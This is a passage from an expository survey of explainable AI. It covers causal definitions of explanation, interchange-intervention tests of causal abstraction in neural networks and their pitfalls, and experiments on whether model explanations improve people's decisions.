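When the asker is unsure how the causes work, an explanation can include part of the causal model. Halpern and Pearl borrow the case of Mr Johansson, who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing and has lung cancer. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer needs to hear about his job, while someone who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer. The formal definition doesn't quite cover the second case, because its fourth condition requires that the asker not already know the fact, even when the mechanism is all they are missing. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) reviews a version of the definition that allows a cause the asker already knows, and calls such an explanation trivial.

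An explanation can also be partial. If the journalist learns only that the applicant's income was −0.5, she can't be sure it caused the refusal, because the cut-off may have been −1 and the cause may have been a debt. Halpern and Pearl measure how good a partial explanation is by the probability that it is a cause, given that it is true. If she thinks the cut-off was 0 for nine in ten refused applicants with this income, "his income was −0.5" has a goodness of 0.9.

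This makes explanation depend on the asker, as a unified framework would need to, but only on what he knows and not on what he wants. The applicant in the example learns that the cut-off was high this month, which helps him if he can wait for it to fall. If he needs the money now, he would rather know that an income of 0 would have been enough.

### Variables, detail and relevance

Causal modelling specifies what would make a claim about a model true, so it helps a great deal with the first requirement, which is to state exactly what an explanation explains. It also helps with the fourth, because interventions can refute causal claims. But someone has to choose the variables, the level of detail and the question before there is a causal claim to test.

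The choice of variables can determine whether an explanation exists. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that has sound but no picture. The owner knows that the picture tube may have failed, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for no known reason. If the unknown reasons are exogenous, nothing in the model fully explains the blank screen. If we name them and make them an endogenous variable, that variable can serve as an explanation. Halpern and Pearl note that people often do this, for instance when they introduce gods to explain mysterious events or name a cluster of symptoms. The bank could do the same by adding a variable called "creditworthiness" that is low whenever an applicant's income is below the cut-off. "Your creditworthiness was low" would then meet all four conditions for the refused applicant, even though he would learn very little from it.

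Karimi reports that some critics of structural causal models doubt that variables and equations suit human reasoning. People ask what would have happened if a certain object hadn't been there, or if a reasonable person had acted instead, and such questions are hard to express as a change in the value of a variable.

The right level of detail is just as hard to derive. Causal abstraction can test whether a simpler model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a network's exact causal model, but several simpler models may pass this test, and people with different aims may want different ones.

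Relevance is a separate problem, because an event usually has many causes. Halpern and Pearl suggest that we want an explanation to be likely to be true, likely to be a cause if it is true, and informative enough that knowing it in advance would have raised our estimate of the event's probability. Oxygen was almost certainly present at a forest fire, but learning this beforehand would hardly have raised anyone's estimate of the chance of a fire. These aims often conflict, and they admit that their definition provides no way to balance them.

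*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) extends the definition to questions of the form "why this rather than that?", much as van Fraassen did without causal models. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds a speaker who chooses what to tell the listener, and draws on research into how people infer more from a remark than its literal meaning. Both make relevance more precise, but they base it on the question or the conversation rather than on the causal model.

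The regulator's case shows that relevance can also be a moral matter. Beckers proposes that a model is fair if a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, is never an actual cause of the decision through unfair routes alone. To apply this definition, someone must first specify which routes are unfair. Suppose growing up in a poor neighbourhood lowers people's incomes, and the bank refuses them because their incomes are low. The regulator can use a causal model to trace each step of that route, but she has to decide whether the route is unfair.

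## Tests of causal explanations on trained networks

Researchers can intervene on every part of a neural network, so if experiments can single out one correct explanation of any complicated system, they should be able to do so for a network. Researchers explain a network by proposing a causal model simple enough to follow, then testing whether the network behaves the same way.

### Swapping a value between two runs

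Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explained the usual test with a network that adds three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. A person might add x and y first and then add z, and the network might do the same. This hypothesis is a small causal model:

a = x + y

output = a + z

It also has to name a location L in the network where the network stores a. Researchers then carry out an *interchange intervention*, which swaps an internal value between two runs:

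1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations at L with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same swap in the simple model. There a changes from 3 to 9 while z is still 3, so the model predicts 12.
5. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

A single success is weak evidence. If L stored x + z instead, the swap would produce 4 + 6 + 2, which is also 12. Taking the new activations from a run on (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

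| What L stores | Output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| x | 9 |
| y | 10 |
| z | 12 |
| x + y | 13 |
| x + z | 15 |
| y + z | 16 |
| x + y + z | 19 |

The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs. If the network matches the simple model for every pair, and also passes the corresponding test for z, the simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks this relation down into three operations: leaving out some of the network's variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

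Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output) / (swaps tried)

The test has a clear advantage over probes, which can detect information that the network never uses, because swapping unused information does not change the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the test to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network based on the language model BERT was right 88 per cent of the time, and the other, an older type, was right 46 per cent of the time. The swaps showed that the BERT model partly followed the logical steps that the task's designers had used to work out the answers. The weaker network showed no such structure.

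A network need not store a in neurons of its own. Suppose it has two neurons, and later adds their values to get its output:

h1 = 2a − z

h2 = 2z − a

Swapping either neuron alone gives the wrong answer. But we can recover a and z from the two neurons together, since a = (2h1 + h2)/3 and z = (h1 + 2h2)/3. For the input (1, 2, 3), both neurons equal 3. If we convert them to a and z, change a to 9 and convert back, we get h1 = 15 and h2 = −3, which add up to 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

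A reversible translation of this kind is called an *alignment map*. The most widely used method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that the network's outputs after swaps match the simple model's as often as possible. The original version searches only over rotations of the activations.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied this method to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. They trained it to add three numbers from 1 to 10, x, y and z, without error, and tested seven hypotheses about each layer. They could locate x, y and z separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, no hypothesis about a single number or a partial sum was fully accurate. The most accurate partial-sum hypothesis was x + y, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right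 and has no access to z when it processes y.

The hypothesis that a layer holds whatever determines the total was perfectly accurate in every layer, but it explains almost nothing about how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues therefore recommend judging a hypothesis by its strength as well as its accuracy. When they combined simple models by applying different ones to different inputs, the combination was less accurate the more inputs it was meant to explain.

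### Searching small networks for every explanation

A high score would be most useful if only one explanation could achieve it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one could by training networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

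One of two common ways to explain a trained network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that produces the right outputs by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical operations, for a total of 45,543.

The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Several algorithms can compute XOR. For example, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found both in the same network with an IIA of 100 per cent. Together, the two had 159 possible locations. Most of these explanations contradict each other because they differ on which steps the network takes or where it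 takes them.

The team repeated the search on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one location for an algorithm. The true circuit counts are higher because the search skipped larger circuits.

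XOR has only four possible inputs, so each test rules out relatively few explanations, and we should expect many to pass. Fewer might pass on harder tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained the same small network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, but it levelled off after four operations. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

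Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because it uses one more neuron.

Newer work suggests that language models have the same problem to some extent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found it in Pythia, a family of open language models, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models as they answered ordinary questions. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

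It matters whether the alternative circuits do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits with different parts carried out identical functions, so a developer could use any of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices that a competent analyst could defend, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. That is more worrying for a bank that has to file an explanation with a regulator, because the explanation would depend on which analyst the bank hired.

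### A flexible enough map can fit any algorithm

The alignment map can also make a network appear to compute a variable that it doesn't compute. For example, a network might add x, y and z in one step and store the total t in one neuron, while another neuron holds a copy of z that nothing later in the network uses. This network never computes a = x + y, but a researcher looking for a can choose a map that computes it as t − z.

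For the input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold t = 6 and z = 3, so a = 3. For (4, 5, 6), they hold t = 15 and z = 6, so a = 9. The researcher replaces a = 3 with a = 9 in the first case and translates back, which gives t = 9 + 3 = 12. The network outputs 12, as the false hypothesis predicts, and the same happens for every pair of inputs. The IIA is 100 per cent even though the map did the addition that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

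Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is possible in general. If researchers may use any reversible map, and swap only values that occur on real inputs, then *every* algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of *every* network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, as strings of text do.
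- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Each layer still contains the whole input, so a flexible map can extract whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. It can then translate the swapped values back into activations that produce the predicted answer, because each output has activations that lead to it.

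Sutter, Minder and colleagues then trained such maps, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm checks the order in which the names appear, then chooses one. With a powerful non-linear map, it matched Pythia models of every size they tried, including two that never learned the task. It also matched models with random parameters, with an IIA of 100 per cent. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so the problem seems to extend beyond the cases it covers.

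In a separate experiment on comparing pairs of vectors, one algorithm was hard to fit and stayed at about 50 per cent with every type of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of the map they trained.

Philosophers had met a similar difficulty long before. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that early accounts took a physical system to carry out a computation if some mapping links the states of the two. A series of "triviality arguments" then convinced many that this condition was too easy to meet. Requiring the mapping to respect interventions makes the condition stricter, but the theorem shows that it is still too easy to meet.

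An IIA of 100 per cent is therefore uninformative until researchers specify which maps they allow. That choice depends on how they think networks encode information. If each concept has its own neurons, no map is necessary. If concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, linear maps are enough. If the encoding can take any form, researchers need non-linear maps, and no result could then count against any hypothesis. So a theory of interpretability based on causal abstraction has to include a claim about encoding, and that claim needs its own evidence.

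That evidence is hard to get because interchange interventions, a natural way to find out how networks encode information, require assuming an answer first. Encouragingly, Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that with linear maps, the match to the Pythia model improved roughly as the model learned the task, whereas with powerful non-linear maps, the match was just as good before the model had learned anything. They say this inclines them towards the linear view, but they cannot formally justify favouring it. Other researchers have strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those.

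### Restricting the maps

Allowing only linear maps does not exclude the false explanation of the adding network, since t − z is a linear formula. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the same problem occurs in practice. They describe a language model that uses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections cannot change the model's behaviour. But a linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that swapping "man" for "woman" appears to change "is" to "are". A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model's verb depends on the subject's gender.

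They call the result a *parasite feature*. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, linked only by the map. They found such features in models trained on two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching the network's behaviour under intervention is necessary for an explanation to be correct, but not sufficient. Their account is incomplete because it requires the two directions to be "causally independent", which they concede is difficult to define for a deep network.

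This continues an earlier dispute. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway and so give a false picture of how the network normally works. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway is not necessarily a fault. According to Méloux and colleagues, part of the reply was that the explanation still lets people predict and control the network. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose of the explanation.

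A stricter rule would require each variable of the simple model to have its own block of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without this match between variables and blocks, two models can agree perfectly under intervention without showing where the network represents each variable. The rule would reject the false explanation of the adding network, because t − z depends on both neurons, but it would also reject the correct explanation of the network that stored 2a − z and 2z − a.

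Another restriction is that a map must work on new cases. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. This is a good way to catch maps that have only memorised their training examples. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise think that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to which maps to admit. However, new cases would not expose the map in the adding network, because that map gives the right answer for every possible input. To find the mistake, someone would have to look at the network's connections and notice that nothing uses the copy of z.

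### How certain is a score?

Even with a suitable map, researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) objects that they often report the average score without a margin of error. They may also check the results as they come in and stop when the score seems good, which makes ordinary margins of error too narrow.

If the number of swaps n is fixed in advance, the true score lies within

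√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 swaps and a probability of 95 per cent, the margin is 0.019. A margin that remains valid however often the researcher looks has to be wider, and the simplest version gives 0.046.

Asiaee also uses a more efficient method based on betting. For each possible value of the true score, an imaginary gambler starts with one pound and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, he has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching twenty pounds. Researchers can therefore discard any value against which he reaches twenty pounds, and they can check his total at any time. In Asiaee's experiments, this cut the number of runs needed to establish a high score by a factor of 10 to 30.

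Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and made simpler versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee then compared them with the original after swapping units between images at random.

| How the simpler version was made | Agreement when each unit has a 50% chance of a swap | Agreement when it has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units whose activity varies most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
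| Merging units | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Keeping units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 |

All three versions reached a certified score of at least 0.90 with the gentler swaps, the best after only 64 runs, but none did with the harsher swaps. The same explanation can be 99 per cent or 69 per cent faithful, depending on the experiments. Keeping units at random also scored 95 per cent on the gentle test, so a high score on that test doesn't show that anyone has understood the network. Asiaee recommends stating the range of inputs and interventions as part of the claim, and reporting results for several ranges.

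The other main experiment tested five circuits in GPT-2 Small on completing a sentence with the right name. The circuits contained between 3 and 13 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Copying a circuit's activations from a normal run into a run on an altered sentence restored between 95.9 and 97.2 per cent of the normal behaviour. The statistics gave confidence that all five circuits restored at least 95 per cent, so they provided no basis for choosing one.

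Asiaee accepts that the method measures a score reliably but cannot show whether the explanation captures the causal structure of interest. The non-linear maps that matched random language models would presumably receive excellent certificates, because certification protects against luck and selective stopping but not against a test that too many explanations can pass.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

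Some researchers have responded to these difficulties by changing the goal. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for *pragmatic interpretability*. In Joshi and colleagues' summary, researchers should start from an ultimate goal and choose a proxy task, on which success is measurable and would mean progress towards that goal. They should then judge methods by how well they do on the proxy task rather than by how much of the network they explain.

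Suppose researchers want to detect when people use a chatbot to plan a crime. As a proxy, they could test how well different methods pick out harmful requests from a collection that people have already labelled. They could compare a method that analyses the chatbot's activations with a simple one that uses only the text. If the simple method did better, they would have learned something useful without settling what the activations mean.

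The main argument for this approach is that internal measures of success have been unreliable. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers have often judged them by how accurately they reproduce the activations, how few features they use, and how well a written description predicts when each feature is active. Joshi and colleagues accept that many different lists can score about equally well on the first two measures. They also cite a finding that written descriptions can score highly even for random structure. A proxy task would show whether the features are useful.

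The approach also makes the results of Méloux and colleagues less troubling. If 85 circuits all predict what a network will do, a pragmatist can use whichever is most convenient. Méloux and colleagues take this option seriously and compare it with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison works well for explanations that agree in every case, but it is weaker for most explanations of networks, which agree only in the cases someone has tested.

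Joshi and colleagues base their rebuttal on this difference. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if the proxy rules out rival explanations that would fail at the real goal. In the chatbot example, one detector might respond to harmful intentions and another to words such as "explosive". If every harmful request in the collection contains such a word and no harmless one does, both detectors classify every request correctly. But the second would miss a criminal who avoided those words and would flag a mining engineer who used them for legitimate work. To tell the two apart, the collection needs harmful requests without those words and harmless requests with them.

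Evidence suggests that such failures are common. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and others in which methods for steering a model's behaviour became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Detectors built on sparse autoencoders also failed when the data changed. Joshi and colleagues attribute the detectors' failure to training data that did not determine which features would still work on other data, and see it as a reason to improve the method rather than drop it.

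A pragmatist could accept all this and choose better proxies. The collection with the extra requests is still a proxy, and researchers can assemble it without a full account of the chatbot. But to know which requests to add, they need some idea of what the detector might be responding to, and studying the network's internals is one way to get it. Joshi and colleagues call their tools complementary to the pragmatic approach and, like the pragmatist, don't demand complete understanding, only as much evidence as the task requires.

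The case for seeking a complete account of a network's computation is strongest where nobody can write the proxy in advance, because a proxy tests for failures that someone has thought of, while a complete account could reveal others. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that people need to know why a safety-critical system works, and when it will stop working, before they use it. In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues noted that many regard a high-level causal explanation as the gold standard of interpretability, and they presented their study of BERT as proof that researchers could reach it.

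Later results make that original hope harder to sustain. The structure found in BERT was only partial, and Pîslar and colleagues found no exact account of the middle layers even for a model that adds three numbers. Méloux and colleagues also cite work on the computational difficulty of such questions, which suggests that some may be infeasible to answer for large networks. A complete account would also have to specify the permitted maps and the range of interventions, and different choices could produce different accounts.

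How much this matters depends on the question. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network. A developer who wants to correct an error needs only one circuit that she can adjust with predictable results. A regulator, however, may want to know that the network never uses an applicant's neighbourhood. A circuit that ignores the neighbourhood and reproduces every decision in the bank's records would not establish this, because another part of the network might use the neighbourhood for applicants unlike those in the records. That claim covers every route through the network, so a good score on a proxy cannot prove it either. The bank could instead remove the neighbourhood from the network's inputs. This would rule out direct use without any explanation of the network, but the network could still infer the neighbourhood from other information about the applicant.

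## Experiments with people who use explanations

An explanation can pass every test run on a network and still not help the person who reads it. Researchers test whether it helps by giving it to some people and not to others. These experiments also provide evidence about whether a single score could measure the quality of explanations. If it could, the method with the highest score should do best for every task, user and measure of success.

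Researchers mainly measure four things. With a loan officer who uses a bank's model, they can measure *satisfaction* by asking whether he finds its explanations clear and useful. They can measure *trust* by asking how confident he is in the model or by counting how often he follows it. They can test his *ability to predict the model* by asking what score it will give the next applicant. They can check the *quality of his final decisions* by finding out whether the people he lends to repay. Most explanations for a loan officer are meant to improve his decisions, but the other three things are easier to measure.

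### A formula that hid the model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which used either eight features or only two (number of bathrooms and floor area). Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

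In the first experiment, 1,250 people considered 12 apartments each. Everyone except a group who had no model guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions, by about 12 standard errors. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. They would have done better to follow it, since it was more accurate on average than the participants.

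The last two apartments were chosen to mislead people who relied on the model. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and since the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, by about three standard errors. For the other apartment, which had two bathrooms, people with no model made more accurate estimates than people with a model.

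A second experiment with 750 people replaced New York prices with typical American ones and got similar results. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm from the formula disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers in the formula had kept people from noticing the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned half the participants about it. Among those who got no warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than people who didn't see it, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. Among those who were warned, there was no significant difference.

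So the same formula helped people predict the model but made its mistakes harder to catch. People's reported trust was a poor guide to how well they did at either task. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature one (a standardised difference, or Cohen's d, of 0.23), but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

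All the participants were laypeople using one kind of model on one task, and the results on mistakes come from three unusual apartments. A professional valuer might notice a third bathroom without being warned.

### Six attribution methods on three tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, help people learn to predict the classifier's answers. Each participant studied 15 images over three sessions, along with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map for each image. After each session, participants predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps. One group never saw maps, and another saw maps unrelated to the classifier. Of the 1,150 people who took part, about 240 remained for each task after screening, or 30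 in each group.

In one task, the classifier used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. In another, the classifier separated two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, the classifier confused two kinds of fox, and Colin and colleagues tested whether maps helped people predict when it would be wrong. They divided the accuracy of people who had seen maps by that of people who hadn't, so a score above 1 means the maps helped. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

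| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Saliency rose from joint last of the six real methods on the first task to joint first on the second, but the scores for leaves are so close together that chance could have produced the order. If six methods were equally good, the top method would change between the two tasks five times out of six. The experiment does establish that the size of the benefit depends on the task. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, improved people's accuracy by a third on one task and did not improve it on another.

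The researchers also scored the maps for faithfulness with a popular test that removes the highest-ranked features, here pixels. Faithfulness did not predict usefulness, and on the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. A map that highlights snow reveals how the husky classifier works, but one that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show which ear shape the classifier associates with each kind of fox. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The experiment measured only how well people could predict the classifier's output, so it doesn't show which maps would improve a decision.

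### The same fraud analysts in two experiments

Two linked studies tested explanations on the same three fraud analysts as they did their normal job, reviewing online purchases that a fraud model is unsure about. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first study. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the second, which repeated the first under more realistic conditions. In both studies, the analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's risk score added, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or a similar tool called TreeInterpreter, and listed the six features that contributed most to the score.

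| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Choices | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or refer to a senior analyst |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Accuracy with data only | 62% | 77% |
| Accuracy with data and score | 51% | 82% |
| Accuracy with data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% |
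| Seconds per decision with data only | 60 | 79 |
| Seconds with data and score | 45 | 51 |
| Seconds with data, score and explanation | 43–50 | 58–67 |

Neither study found good evidence that explanations made analysts more accurate when they already had the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of Jesus and colleagues, and say the earlier study found that explanations significantly raised accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the improvement over the score alone was not significant. The studies differ more on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the earlier study and raised it in the later one.

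The share of fraudulent purchases can change a ranking even if people behave the same way. Suppose the analysts in the first study had caught the same proportion of frauds and blocked the same proportion of honest purchases, but only 15 per cent of purchases had been fraudulent. Their accuracy would have been about 77 per cent with the data alone, 72 per cent with the score, and 78 to 80 per cent with the score and an explanation. Explanations would then have ranked first instead of the data alone. The score would still have ranked last, so its better result in the second study must have some other cause. The analysts may have judged better when fraud was about as common as they were used to, but with only three analysts, the better result could also be chance.

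Accuracy is a poor measure of this job. At the real fraud rate, an analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts in the study were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the shop $300 and blocking an honest one costs it $80. If all purchases had equal value, approving everything would lose about 13 per cent of the possible revenue. The analysts lost 8.9 per cent with the score alone and between 9.7 and 11.6 per cent with an explanation. This difference was not significant, but the explanations did slow the analysts down significantly.

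The second study also included fake explanations. Some listed random features, and others listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts rated their information as much worse when the explanations were fake, but their decisions were about as good as with real explanations.

The analysts felt surer of their decisions when they had real explanations. They said they were certain of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 per cent with LIME, although losses were highest with LIME. Their opinions of LIME also seem to have changed between the studies. It was their least favourite tool in the first study, but in the second they rated the information they were given highest when it included LIME. The two questionnaires asked different things, so this is only weak evidence that satisfaction is unstable.

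With only three analysts, the researchers could not assign people to conditions at random, so they ran the conditions in a fixed order. Amarasinghe and colleagues think that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations as the experiment went on. Such learning could matter a great deal in a job that people do for years, but researchers have paid it little attention. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis of studies in which people and AI make decisions together, lists ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task.

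### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a prediction in fluent prose. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared such explanations with highlighted words in software that detects fake reviews. Participants preferred the prose on all six scales, with very large standardised differences for satisfaction (1.27) and trust (1.19). They also thought it supported decisions better, but the study did not check their decisions.

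In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people recruited online to judge either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

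The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, and the choice of condition accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation. But people who read the neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. A follow-up analysis suggests that this didn't improve accuracy because they followed the model more when it was wrong as well as when it was right. The explanations came from a model that is now old. Marusich and colleagues compared them with text from newer models and don't expect the pattern to change much, but they haven't tested this on people.

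They also describe an experiment by Martens and others (2025), who turned SHAP values into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the raw values in 93 per cent of cases, and the stories tended to greatly improve their understanding of how the model reasoned. Yet the users were no more likely to agree with the model.

These results match earlier findings. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, which Marusich and colleagues cite, found that adding explanations to a prediction often doesn't improve people's decisions more than the prediction alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that in fact-checking, attributions and examples have seemed to do little to help people judge claims, and can lead them to rely on demonstrably wrong advice.

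*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest exception. It reports three experiments with science and engineering students. In the first, 27 students had to find the missing panel in patterns of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, but was 49 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

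In the other two experiments, each student received one kind of help. In one, 100 students solved the same kind of puzzle, and in the other, 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had 20 students. The AI was right on six questions out of ten, so a student who always followed it would score 60 per cent.

| Help given with the AI's answer | Shape puzzles | Logic questions |
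|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 57% | 72.5% |
| Probability of each possible answer | 60.5% | 47% |
| Explanation by an expert | Not tested | 55.5% |

On the logic questions, students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5 per cent. Those who also read a language model's explanation scored significantly higher. They accepted 89 per cent of the AI's correct answers, compared with 62.5 per cent for the answer-only group, and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5 per cent. Explanations in this literature rarely help people with both, and these students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

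On the shape puzzles, the two kinds of help ranked in the opposite order, but no form of help differed significantly from the AI's answer alone. The results therefore show that a benefit failed to carry over to another task, but they don't establish that the ranking reversed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written arguments suit questions posed in words, whereas readers have to translate a written description of shapes back into a picture. They acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause. ChatGPT-5 wrote the logic explanations and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the puzzle explanations, so their quality may have differed too.

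Here is how the measures compare in five of these experiments.

| What the researchers added | Satisfaction or trust | Predicting the model | Final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-feature formula (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Slightly more stated confidence in one experiment, but no more reliance | Better | No better, and worse on some unusual apartments |
| Attributions for a fraud score (Amarasinghe and colleagues) | More confidence | Not measured | No better, and slower |
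| Prose about incomes and pupils (Marusich and colleagues) | More reliance on the model | Not measured | No better |
| Explanations of shape puzzles (Cohen and colleagues, first experiment) | More confidence | Not measured | No better |
| Prose about logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | Highest ratings | Not measured | Better |

In most of the experiments, explanations made people more confident or more reliant on the model, whether or not their decisions improved. If a bank chose its explanations by asking loan officers which ones they liked, the officers could become more confident without being right more often.

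### Experts and lay users

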